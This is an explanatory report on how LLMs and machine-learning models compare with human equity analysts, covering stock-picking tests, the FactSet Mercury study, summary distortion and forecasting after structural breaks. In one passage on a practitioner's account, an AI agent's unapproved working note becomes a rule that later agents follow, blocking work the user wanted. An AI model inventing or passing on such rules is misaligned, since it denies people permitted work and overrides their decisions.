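Masking clearly changed the reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave for its purchases but barely changed its results. With real tickers visible, the model cited remembered facts about brands and industries, and even a jump in one chipmaker's shares on a particular October day, although it had received only price data. With masked data, it referred only to recent returns and price swings. Across ten periods of about 43 trading days, its median return was −2.1% with real names and −1.8% without them.

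The next table shows the results of the main contest, which varied widely, and how the researchers divided each model's return. Each day they estimated the return common to all the shares, then how much shares with certain traits, such as strong recent gains or large price swings, earned beyond that. The rest is the model's selection return, its gain or loss from choosing particular shares.

| Model | Total return | Common part | Traits | Selection |
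|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Chinese share index | 36.9% | | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
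| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total return because the researchers averaged each model's runs for the parts but used the median run for the total. Five models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a loss from selection, and its gain from selection was close to zero. The other four beat the index because they held shares with traits that did well in those two years.

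All ten models gained from the traits of the shares they chose, including the one that lost a quarter of its money. Choosing shares with the right traits could be a skill, but an investor can get the same exposure from a simple formula. Conventional machine learning did as well with less risk. The best of 18 such models, trained on earlier price data, gained 86.6% and never fell more than 7.4% from a peak, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell by as much as 24.5%.

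This test poorly reflects analysts' work. The models had only prices and trading volumes, without the accounts and news that LLMs are best at reading. Masking also removes legitimate knowledge that analysts use every day, such as how a liquor company makes its money.

### Picking American and Spanish shares

Wang's test includes news. Six models from four companies traded the 56 US shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026, years that include a crash, a long decline and a rally. They made decisions after every fifth trading day and saw only headlines already published. Each model traded each period with real names and with aliases, totaling 91 runs.

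No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common share traits explained. In the median run, that exposure explained 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision on a random share from the same sector on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. All five models that traded more than a few times bought the shares with the most positive news, but the news score had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. Wang retested two models without headlines, and they did just as well. A share price usually reflects a headline before a model that trades the next morning can profit from it.

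The six models were small and mid-size, so stronger ones might do better, but a single good run wouldn't be enough evidence of that. Two runs of the same model with the same settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. *Fortune*'s single round of 50 forecasts has a similar weakness, although each forecast had its own outcome.

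The most favorable result comes from a live test in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk of Spain's stock-market regulator. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score 35 Spanish shares at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They then simulated a portfolio that bought the five highest-scoring shares and bet against the five lowest.

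| How the researchers used the chatbots | Average monthly gain over the index | Share of correct calls on whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions, with people correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The gain from the simple question was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The detailed instructions specified twelve measures, such as the price-earnings ratio and recent price gains, and the weight of each in the score. Some of the extra gain may therefore come from the researchers' formula, which a spreadsheet could apply. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, the researchers also didn't check how much of the gain came from the traits of the shares, and ten months is a short period.

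People found many errors to correct. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of the Spanish travel-technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign, combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, or gave every bank the same score. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report that such errors became less common over the ten months but did not disappear. Correcting them raised the monthly gain but not the share of correct calls. The researchers sometimes continued making corrections after the first trading day of the month, when they could already see how prices were moving. They used only earlier information, but the price moves could still have influenced their corrections.

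*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies of LLMs that trade, cautions that profits in simulations of past markets don't by themselves show an advantage investors could use. Most of these tests score short-term trading, so they don't directly measure how well a model could do an analyst's work. A model could forecast a company's profits well and still fail to beat the market over a month, because the share price may already reflect the same forecast.

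### Why clean five-year tests have to wait

Live tests and tests on data from after a model's training cutoff are the cleanest, but they cover only the time since that cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff is December 2023, so a two-year forecast of 2025 earnings, made at the start of 2024, could not be scored until early 2026. For a three-year forecast of 2026 earnings, most results will appear in early 2027. For newer models, the longest possible clean test is even shorter.

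A five-year forecast by a model with a 2026 cutoff cannot be scored before 2031. If it concerns earnings for the whole of 2031, scoring will mostly have to wait until early 2032, when most companies report them. By then, probably nobody will be using the model, and investors will want to know about its successors, which will need another five years to test. The test would also cover only one period of economic history. If that period included a recession or a war, the scores would depend heavily on whether the model had expected it.

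Testing a current model on older forecasts is unreliable because its training data may include the outcomes, and this contamination is probably worse over long horizons. Few people remember how a mid-sized company's shares moved on a given day in 2016, but if its profits then grew tenfold in five years, journalists will have written about it many times, and their articles will be in the model's training data. An LLM that seems to pick future winners from their 2016 accounts may have been trained on text that reveals how those companies did.

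Masking would help, but it is harder for company filings than for prices. Annual sales of $383 billion still identify a masked filing as Apple's from 2023. Besides hiding company names, Wang had to disguise well-known people and products in the headlines and rescale dollar amounts per share. The more a researcher removes, the closer the filing comes to a set of anonymous numbers, which a random forest can already use. Forecasting profits five years ahead probably depends a good deal on knowing the industry, and masking removes that kind of knowledge.

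Another way is to train a new model only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers could use a model trained on nothing written after 2015 to forecast 2020 earnings, and score it today. Gao and colleagues cite a recent model of this kind with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion words and word fragments filtered by date. It is smaller than any of the 13 LLMs that did worse than the median analyst at forecasting one quarter ahead, so researchers would learn little about the models investors use now, even from a clean five-year test of it.

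## What happened when analysts received a generative AI tool

In Cao and colleagues' study, a program combined human and machine forecasts, which improved accuracy. Working analysts, however, are more likely to use AI as an assistant that helps them write reports. On December 14, 2023, FactSet, which sells financial data and software to analysts, launched an LLM assistant called Mercury. Analysts can ask it in plain English which companies have rising debt, for example, and it answers with figures and charts from FactSet's databases.

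*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) treats the launch as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people and not for others. The latest version, from September 2026, covers 39,176 reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. The reports come from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers, but JPMorgan and Wells Fargo produced about 60% of them.

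### Comparing reports that cite FactSet with reports that don't

The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury. But analysts name their data providers under charts and tables, so the researchers separated the reports that cited FactSet, about a third of the total, from the rest. They measured how much the FactSet reports changed after the launch and subtracted the change in the other reports over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy earnings season.

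FactSet reports cited about 19 sources on average before the tool's launch and 24 after it, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat, so the launch seems to have added about five sources per report. The full estimate also controls for the date, the analyst, and the company and the broker in each year, so it comes largely from comparing reports by the same analyst.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted the sources, topics and methods. The sources include charts, tables and transcripts of calls with managers. Topics range from a product launch to interest rates, and methods include valuation ratios and trend analysis. Two students checked 198 passages and found that the model missed or misread about 3% of sources, 11% of topics and 9% of methods.

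The table adds up the paper's separate estimates for each type of source, topic and method.

| Count per report | Average before the launch | Estimated rise | Rise in % | Rise in %, reports of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 19.2 | 4.9 | 26% | 12% |
| Topics | 23.7 | 5.8 | 24% | 9% |
| Methods | 8.1 | 1.7 | 21% | 10% |

Comparing reports of similar length removes more than half of each rise. The researchers prefer the larger figures because they regard longer reports as part of the tool's effect. That is reasonable for measuring what Mercury changed, but a longer report is not necessarily better.

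The November 2025 version reported larger increases of 40%, 34% and 25%. It matched FactSet reports with similar reports by other analysts, whereas the latest version mainly compares reports by the same analyst. Some of the original effect probably came from differences between analysts who cite FactSet and those who don't.

### What the comparison has to assume

The comparison is valid only if both groups of reports would have changed by the same amount without Mercury. The evidence for this is fairly good. The gap between the groups was mostly stable through 2023 and then widened in the first quarter of 2024. When Xue and colleagues repeated the test with reports that cited FactSet's rivals Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ, they found no similar jump.

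It is less certain that analysts who cited FactSet after the launch had used its AI. FactSet is mainly a database, and the share of reports citing it doubled from about 25% to 50% by the end of 2024, so the reports in the FactSet group were changing too. The increase in sources also came almost immediately, although FactSet's preview program for AI products had just over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 financial year. The researchers ran an AI-writing detector on a small sample. It flagged FactSet reports more often after the launch, but the result was only marginally significant.

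The researchers describe their estimates as the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added AI. The effect of using an AI tool could be larger, because some analysts in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT or their bank's own assistant.

### Slightly faster reports, less accurate forecasts

About 29% of all reports came out within three days of a company's results. Before the launch, FactSet reports were 4 percentage points less likely than other reports to come out that quickly. They became 3.3 points more likely to do so after it, which roughly closed the gap. The gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers reweighted the reports to make the two groups more alike, or when they compared reports within the same month.

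Forecasts in the FactSet reports became less accurate. Xue and colleagues score each EPS forecast against other analysts' forecasts for the same company over the previous 90 days:

score = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors.

If the median error is 20 cents and the standard deviation is 10 cents, an analyst who misses by 14 cents scores 0.6. The launch lowered the score of FactSet reports by 0.157, which in this example means missing by 15.6 cents instead of 14. The drop ranged from about 0.10 to 0.20 across the paper's checks. It was only marginally significant when the researchers compared the same analyst's forecasts for the same company.

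The 2025 version measured errors in raw dollars and reported that they rose by 44 cents a share, or 59%. The latest version includes a measure relative to other analysts' average error on the same company, and by that measure errors rose by about 6%. The smaller figure is more credible because it doesn't give extra weight to high-EPS companies.

### Whether richer reports contain more insight

In *The upside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement (2026) reports the rises of 26%, 24% and 21%, adds that the reports came out sooner, and concludes that AI improves investment analysis. The post doesn't mention forecast accuracy. Henry Zhang objected in a comment that source, topic and method counts measure effort and rise automatically when text becomes easier to produce. Zhang asked whether the same analysts' forecasts became more accurate, whether their revisions came earlier, and whether prices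 reacted more.

The paper gives at least partial evidence that accuracy fell, reports came out slightly earlier, and investors reacted less. The extra trading in a company's shares around the time a FactSet report was published fell by 21% of the average for all reports.

The additional material was still informative. GPT-4o-mini also recorded whether each source pointed to higher or lower earnings, and these signals predicted the following year's change in earnings about as well in FactSet reports after the launch as in other reports. The reports didn't become more repetitive or harder to read. Institutional clients have long valued industry knowledge above EPS forecasts, and industry topics rose by 26%, so some clients may have preferred the longer reports, though the weaker trading reaction provides no evidence that they did.

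### Limited attention as an explanation

Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury gave analysts more evidence than they had time to check and weigh. An analyst might find that a company's orders are rising, its main customer is in trouble and its costs are falling. Each fact is useful, but the analyst still has to combine them into a single EPS figure.

If this is right, accuracy should fall most for analysts who are short of time. The researchers split the sample in three ways.

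| Measure of workload | Change in score, busier analysts | Change in score, less busy analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies the analyst follows | −0.174 | 0.044 |
| Size of the analyst's team (small teams are busier) | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Revised forecasts for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

The pattern is consistent, but none of the three differences between busier and less busy analysts is significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. The researchers used a more lenient one-sided test.

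They also measured how much the signals in a report disagreed with one another. Signals in FactSet reports became slightly more mixed after the launch, and reports whose signals were more mixed had less accurate forecasts. Multiplying the two estimates (0.016 × 0.256) gives a fall of only 0.004 in the accuracy score, so conflicting evidence, at least as measured here, accounts for about 3% of the total loss.

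The researchers also gave a random forest the signals from each report, along with the company's accounts and the recent consensus. Its forecasts did not get worse for FactSet reports after the launch, which the researchers take as evidence that the information was sound and analysts had trouble using it. But the forest could have forecast well from the consensus and past earnings even if the new signals were useless. The researchers also concede some look-ahead contamination, because the forest trained on some later reports before forecasting earlier ones.

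Accuracy fell no more in reports published within three days of results than in later ones, which is evidence against the rival explanation that analysts published faster and checked less.

Other studies of analysts and AI have found the opposite. Bertomeu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate when they lost the tool. Xue and colleagues suggest that the results differ because ChatGPT mostly saves time on routine work, while Mercury adds material that somebody has to read. Their results are harder to reconcile with those of Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu, who found in *AI-powered Analysts* that analysts at brokers with more AI integration forecast more accurately, partly because AI offset the effects of fatigue and optimism. That comparison has its own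 selection problem, since brokers that adopt more AI may also have better analysts or more money. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether AI tools make analysts' forecasts better or worse on average.

### When one model summarizes and another decides

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM summaries, which analysts can use to reduce their reading, lead to the same investment view as the original documents. They used 300 management reports (the part of a quarterly filing in which managers discuss results) and 297 earnings call transcripts. The documents came from about 100 of the largest US companies and covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year.

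One LLM summarized each document in 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A second LLM received either the full text or the summary and estimated the probabilities that the share price would fall by more than 5% over the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or stay between those limits. The researchers used the most likely outcome as the model's prediction.

LLMs often give different answers to the same question, so some views would change even without a summary. The researchers therefore also had the deciding model read the same full text again. The table shows how often the view changed from the one based on the first reading.

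| What the deciding model read | Management reports, first version | Earnings calls, first version | Management reports, latest version | Earnings calls, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| One-pass summary | 33.0% | 23.9% | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Audited summary | 20.3% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The first version used one deciding model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the latest averages its results with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. In both versions, a one-pass summary changed the view far more often than rereading did, and in the latest it did so more than four times as often for both kinds of document.

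Summaries of management reports tended to keep headline results and drop the context needed to interpret them. Such context, including caveats, comparisons and offsetting news, made up 25% of the facts in the original reports but 9% of those in the summaries. Where the original view had changed, adding the missing context back restored it in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the researchers added random or boilerplate facts.

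In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers said they could not yet estimate how much business they might win from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defense system, and warned that they could not rule out further charges on older programs. One summary called Golden Dome a main source of new upside and left out the warning. Given that summary, the model making the decision predicted that the share price would rise. Its prediction was neutral when it was given the full transcript or a summary that kept both qualifications.

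Telling the summarizing model to preserve context reduced how often summaries of management reports changed the view, from about 31% to 21%. For the audited summaries, two models each wrote a summary, and an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps on its own) checked their disagreements against the original and picked one. Audited summaries did only slightly better than the instruction, and the difference was not statistically significant. They still changed the view for about one document in five.

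Klement's *Flippin' heck* (2026), which uses the 11% and 9% figures, describes the changes as switches between buy and sell. But they also include moves to or from neutral, and the models were not giving buy or sell advice. The main test measured consistency and did not compare the views with later share prices, so a changed view was not necessarily wrong. A reader of the post pointed out that the models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

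Some evidence suggests that the changes matter for forecasts. In a commercial product that predicts share returns, replacing full documents with simple summaries made the predictions less accurate. Audited summaries made them 8.3% more accurate than full documents did, on a measure of how well predicted and actual returns line up. The researchers kept the underlying figures confidential.

Lee and colleagues tested only one summary followed by one decision, but a research process may have many more steps. As a rough illustration, if each of three steps had a 75% chance of preserving the original view, and a lost view never returned, about 42% of views would remain after the third.

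### What practitioners found

CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, has published accounts from people who use such systems. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes one quarterly cycle covering about 20 companies. The team wanted to ask the same questions about every company in the same order, and it kept evidence from filings separate from calculations and from judgment.

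Consistency was the easier part. An AI agent once wrote two sentences as a working thought, and they ended up in the record of the team's rules. Nobody had approved them, but they weren't marked as provisional, so later agents treated them as a rule, which eventually blocked work that Lozovoy wanted done. The process also had to keep track of which source took precedence, whether an action had happened, and whether unfinished work was still shown as unfinished.

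The mistake in the rules resembles the one in the Lockheed Martin summary. In both cases, the wording was passed on without its qualification, and the next model had no way to detect the omission. Lozovoy's remedy is to keep sources, approved rules and gaps in the evidence visible, and to turn each correction into a procedure. The account covers one team for one quarter, so it can't show how common such failures are.

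In *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, Kanokogi (2026) notes that LLMs now pass mock versions of all three CFA exams. But AI agents that do investment research can still miss inconsistent assumptions or claims by managers that an experienced analyst would question. Kanokogi expects analysts to spend less time producing research and more time judging whether the AI's work is good enough to act on.

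Judging the tool's output takes attention, and in the FactSet study accuracy fell mainly for analysts who had little to spare. If a bank used the time AI saves to assign each analyst more companies, its forecasts might therefore become less accurate, even if every report looked more thorough.

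## Forecasting after structural breaks: economic shocks in 47 countries

A common argument for keeping human analysts is that they notice structural breaks, while models keep applying old patterns. A structural break is a lasting change in the relation between the data a model uses and the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a retailer has long earned about 5 cents of profit per dollar of sales, and a model uses this to forecast its profit. If the figure is 4.8 cents one year and 5.1 the next, that is ordinary noise. If a warehouse fire cuts it to 2 cents for a year before it returns to 5, that is a temporary shock. If a new online rival forces prices down and the figure stays at 3 cents, that is a structural break. A recession that cuts sales by a fifth is not a break if the retailer still earns 5 cents per dollar, because the model's formula still works.

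In the first year, losses from a fire and losses to a rival look much the same in a company's accounts. Someone who reads the news can tell them apart at once, but a model that has only the accounts needs several more years of data.

### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that after a break a forecaster can often do better by keeping some of the data from before it. The older data bias the forecast, but discarding all of them leaves fewer observations, which makes any estimate less precise.

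Suppose a forecaster has four observations from after a break and wants to estimate the new average. Each observation has a random error with a variance of 1, so the mean of the four has an expected squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. Adding four observations from before the break cuts the variance to 1/8. But if the break moved the average by d, half of the data are off by d and the estimate is off by d/2:

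squared error = 1/8 + (d/2)²

The last column of the table gives the older data the weight that makes the error smallest.

| Shift in the average | New data only | All eight, equal weights | All eight, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The best weights always beat using the new data alone, but finding them requires knowing the size of the shift. The forecaster can only estimate it by comparing the average of four new observations with the average of four old ones, and that estimate has a standard error of 0.71. Equal weighting stops helping at a shift of the same size, so the data are too noisy to show whether it is better than using the new data alone when the two are close.

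Researchers who compare machines with analysts have trained their models on anything from one year of data to ten or more. Ham's models did better with the latest ten years than with all past years, so very old data seem to make forecasts worse. But a short window can leave out recessions. The five years to the end of 2007, for example, include no US recession.

### Why long horizons make this worse

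Van Binsbergen and colleagues studied the years from 1986 to 2019, which contain 34 separate one-year periods but only six five-year periods and three ten-year ones. If the 2008 financial crisis changed how companies' earnings behave, the sample has only two complete five-year periods from after the change.

Having thousands of companies in the data helps less than it seems, because a break in the whole economy hits them all at once. Suppose a sample has 5,000 companies and the forecast errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The average error is then as uncertain as if the sample had only

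5,000 / (1 + 4,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent companies. Six five-year periods would contain the equivalent of about 60 independent observations, not 30,000, and doubling the number of companies would add almost nothing.

Ranking companies is easier, since a shock that affects them all equally doesn't change their order. But a structural break can affect companies differently and change the ranking. If interest rates rise after a decade near zero, companies with a lot of debt may all go from doing better than average to doing worse at the same time.

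Long horizons also delay learning, because a model can only train on forecasts whose outcomes are known. In the spring of 2020, the most recent training example for a five-year forecast paired information from the start of 2015 with earnings for 2019. The first example that began with the pandemic was complete only when companies reported their 2024 earnings in early 2025, so retraining the model every day until then would not have helped.

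### Whether finance has enough data for machine learning

Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), all connected with the fund manager AQR, made a wider version of this argument in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* Machine learning's great successes came in tasks such as image recognition, where researchers can collect millions of examples and the right answer is usually clear. In finance, researchers have only one history to learn from and cannot rerun it. The signals that predict share returns are also weak, partly because investors who discover one trade on it until it stops working. They expected machine learning to improve investment methods gradually, not to transform them.

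Weak signals are especially hard to detect when data are scarce. A signal that explains 1% of the variation in an outcome needs about 400 independent observations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With only six observations, a signal would have to explain about two thirds of the variation.

The argument applies mainly to share returns and only partly to earnings. Investors can't make a company's profits less predictable by trading its shares, and next year's earnings are fairly easy to predict from this year's. But Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found that earnings growth over five years persists barely more than chance would produce, so the signal is weak at that horizon too.

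Kelly later co-wrote what amounts to a reply, *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024), which found that models with thousands of parameters predicted the US market's return better than small models, even when trained on only twelve months of data. Nagel (2025) objected that with so few observations, such a model mostly reproduces a simple rule of following recent returns and betting less when the market is volatile. If so, its success isn't evidence that a large model can learn much from a short history.

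Another possible answer is to add more countries, since each has its own economic history.

### Ten crises counted 210 times

*The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye, 2025, early draft) compares analysts with machine-learning models in 47 stock markets, 23 developed and 24 emerging, during more than 200 economic shocks. The models used over 200 items of company data and about 30 monthly economic indicators for each country. The analyst data consist of more than 20 million earnings forecasts.

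The 210 entries in the list of shocks come from only ten events. Four of these (the recession of the early 1990s, the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic) appear once for each of the 47 countries and make up 188 entries. Countries suffered to different degrees, so the extra entries add some information. But for judging how forecasters cope with a new kind of crisis, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 210.

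Most of the ten were also temporary shocks rather than structural breaks, and Ye does not test whether the relation between the data and earnings changed permanently. The clearest candidate for a lasting change is the end of Japan's asset bubble in 1991, which preceded a long stagnation.

Ye reports that analysts were more accurate than the models at the start of a shock. The models treated the first signs of trouble as temporary, while analysts could consider government announcements or supply problems. As the crisis continued, the models adjusted to the new data and the analysts' forecasts became more biased and noisier, so the models became as accurate as the analysts and sometimes more so. In 2020, according to Ye, analysts did better early on, when they expected the pandemic to pass quickly, and lost their lead as they became pessimistic.

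Analysts' early lead was larger in countries with poor public data, such as Turkey, and the models took longer to close it. In countries with good data, such as Germany, the models overtook analysts relatively quickly. In emerging markets, soft information accounted for more of the analysts' accuracy, but their bias and noise grew faster as a crisis went on.

The results by horizon resemble de Silva and Thesmar's for the United States. Analysts did better within a year, and the models caught up beyond two years. Data are thinner at longer horizons. The United Kingdom sample, for example, has 3,432 company-years with a forecast one year ahead and 612 with one four years ahead. At four years, the typical "consensus" comes from a single analyst, and the average overestimate, relative to the share price, is about eleven times as large as at one year.

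The evidence on shocks is much weaker than the number of countries suggests. Ye presents it mostly in charts, without figures for the size of the analysts' lead, and the chart that follows accuracy through a crisis covers only the United States. Ye also chose the shocks with hindsight, so analysts get credit for the crises they correctly saw coming, but the list leaves out the ones they feared that never came. Nobody knows during a crisis whether it is in its early or late stage, so an investor could not easily use the pattern to decide when to switch from analysts to a model.

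The draft's text describes German analysts as too optimistic and Turkish analysts as too pessimistic, but its chart captions reverse this, so the draft does not establish the direction of analysts' bias.

### How the draft measures soft information

The draft uses soft information to mean anything useful that analysts know and the models don't, including local news and site visits. To estimate how much of it analysts have, Ye uses de Silva and Thesmar's method. One model predicts earnings from public data and another predicts the analysts' forecasts from the same data. Subtracting each prediction leaves the part of earnings and the part of each forecast that public data can't explain. Three averages of these leftovers then matter:

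A = leftover earnings × an analyst's leftover forecast = a × S

B = the square of an analyst's leftover forecast = a² × S + N

C = one analyst's leftover × another's, for the same company = a² × S

S is the variance of the soft information, a is the weight analysts give it, and N is the variance of the noise. If A is 0.08, B is 0.13 and C is 0.04, then a is C/A, or 0.5, S is A/a, or 0.16, and N is B − C, or 0.09. The soft information is then typically worth 40 cents a share (the square root of 0.16), but analysts use only half of it, and each adds noise of about 30 cents (the square root of 0.09).

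The third line assumes that analysts agree only because they share information. They may also share mistakes, which seems most likely in a crisis. If common errors raise C from 0.04 to 0.08 while A stays the same, the method estimates a as 1 and S as 0.08. Analysts would then appear to have half as much private information and to use all of it, when only their shared errors had changed.

Ye also concedes that the method assumes the amount of soft information stays constant over time. The draft's main claim is that soft information is most valuable at the start of a shock and then fades. The estimates show it falling as the horizon lengthens, but its decline during a crisis is inferred from the analysts' shrinking lead.

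### Whether good public data favor analysts or machines

The draft concludes that models tend to dominate where information is rich. A few months later, Ye (2025) concluded in *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* that richer information favors analysts, but the two papers measure different things.

| | July draft | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Up to four years | Less than one year |
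| Period | Mainly around crises | All years together |
| Question | How much soft information helps analysts, and when models catch up | How often the analyst is closer than the model |
| Countries | Two groups, with Germany and Turkey as examples | Scores for each country's public information |

For the November paper, Ye built a separate set of models for each country and retrained them every year on the previous five years of data. Whenever an analyst forecast a company's annual earnings, a model made a forecast for the same company on the same day. Two countries had too little data, which left 45. The table shows median errors as a percentage of the share price.

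| Country | Forecasts where the analyst was closer | Analysts' error | Models' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 88.4% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| United States | 87.7% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 78.7% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| China | 76.2% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Hungary | 63.7% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Kuwait | 53.8% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Analysts beat the models most of the time in every country, and more often in Germany than in Turkey. So at horizons under a year, the draft's claim that models dominate where information is rich is wrong. In the draft, Ye planned to test whether better disclosure helps the models but reported no result. The November paper includes such a test, and the result is the opposite of what Ye expected. Each extra point on a 100-point score for a country's data services went with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the analysts' win rate, or 6 percentage points for a country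 that scored 20 points higher.

Some of the draft's narrower findings could still hold. Soft information may account for more of an analyst's accuracy in Turkey than in Germany, even though German analysts beat the models more often. Models may also catch up with analysts sooner in Germany late in a crisis or at longer horizons. But the November paper doesn't test them, since Ye leaves crises for future work.

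The November result has weaknesses of its own, including how poorly the models forecast. On a $50 US share, their median error was $1.80, compared with 20 cents for analysts. If that share trades at 20 times earnings, the company earns only $2.50 a share. On average, the models trailed US analysts by 4.8% of the share price. In Bradshaw and colleagues' study, the random walk never trailed by more than 2.82%, so repeating last year's earnings would probably have beaten Ye's models. Ye wanted the same method in every country, not the strongest one. But a test against weak models can't show what effect good public data have on a contest between analysts and strong models.

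Ye also overstates the precision of the result. The margins of error allow for similarities between forecasts for the same company, but every company in a country has the same information score in a given year. The test on data services has 465,451 forecasts but compares at most 45 countries over seven years. Countries with better data also differ in other ways, such as the size of their companies, and a comparison between countries can't fully account for those differences.

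Ye therefore examined two changes in regulation. In 2018, European rules known as MiFID II began to require fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, and brokers cut their coverage. The models' win rate in Europe then rose by 3 to 4 percentage points relative to other countries. This suggests that part of the analysts' advantage depends on someone paying them to gather information.

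The second change was the adoption of international accounting standards, which make companies' accounts easier to compare. The models' win rate fell by about 19 points afterward, with a standard error of 7. (Ye concludes that this is a gain for machines, but the estimate is a loss.) Ye attributes the fall to analysts making better use of the improved accounts. But the change was also a structural break for models trained on the previous five years of accounts, because items such as operating profit may no longer have meant the same thing. Analysts, unlike the models, could read the new rules. If this is the main reason for the fall, the models' losses should shrink after about five years, once the old accounts have left their training data.

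### Analysts and a machine through two recessions

Ye's draft reports an early lead for analysts in a crisis, but a study of overall US earnings found the reverse. In *The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing*, Bianchi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that analysts and investors make predictable mistakes, especially in turbulent times, while their machine-learning model corrected course abruptly when needed. The model's forecasts of earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's between 2005 and 2023.

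A chart in the NBER summary of the study shows the analysts' and the machine's forecasts through the recessions of 2008 and 2020. Analysts forecast earnings growth of roughly 10% to 20% in most periods and did not foresee how severe either downturn would be. In the financial crisis, overall earnings fell by about a third. The machine's forecasts followed the direction and size of the declines more closely, but they too lagged at major turning points.

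In 2008, the machine-learning model gave weight to warning signs that analysts mostly ignored. Measures of credit risk, Treasury market data and surprises in Federal Reserve policy all moved sharply before earnings fell, while analysts' forecasts mainly reflected recent averages. Such data give much less warning of a pandemic.

The results may differ because the models were trained on different amounts of history. Bianchi and colleagues trained theirs on data from 1970 to 2005, which include five complete US recessions. If Ye's draft used the same five-year window as the November paper, its US models had no recessions in their training data when they forecast those of 2001, 2008 and 2020. A model trained on earlier recessions can learn to recognize a new one, because a recession is usually a temporary shock and not a structural break.

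The studies also evaluate different kinds of forecast. In Ye's short-term comparisons, an analyst forecasts one company's earnings less than a year ahead and can use everything its managers have said since the trouble began. Bianchi and colleagues evaluate forecasts of growth in all companies' combined earnings. Errors specific to one company mostly cancel out in that total, but optimism shared by analysts does not. An analyst who covers twelve chemical companies may be good at judging which will suffer most in a recession but have no special ability to predict one.

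### Mistaking shocks for breaks

Lee, one of the researchers on that study, extended the comparison to individual companies and to horizons of up to five years, whereas De Silva and Thesmar's comparison stopped at three. In *Belief Distortions, Asset Prices, and Unemployment Fluctuations*, Lee (2025) found that the machine's squared errors were lower than analysts' at every horizon, both for the S&P 500 and for single companies, and that the gap widened with the horizon. For years three to five, however, Lee had to use the single long-term growth rate that analysts publish. The test runs from 2005 to 2023, which covers only three complete, separate five-year periods.

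Lee also ran the standard test of whether changes in a forecast predict its errors. The slope for analysts' forecasts of earnings growth was −0.433 at one year and −0.818 at five years. So when analysts raised their forecast of growth five years ahead by 10 percentage points, about 8 of those points typically turned out to be wrong. The machine's slope was close to zero. De Silva and Thesmar pointed out that random noise in forecasts also makes this slope negative, so overreaction may not explain all of the result.

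According to Lee, forecasters give recent years too much weight and treat temporary changes as lasting because their memory fades. Suppose an analyst expects an industry to grow by 5% a year and always gives the latest year a weight of 25%. One year of −15% lowers the expected rate to zero, and after four years of 5% growth it has recovered only to 3.4%. This analyst behaves like a model with a short training window, which adapts quickly to lasting changes but overreacts to temporary ones.

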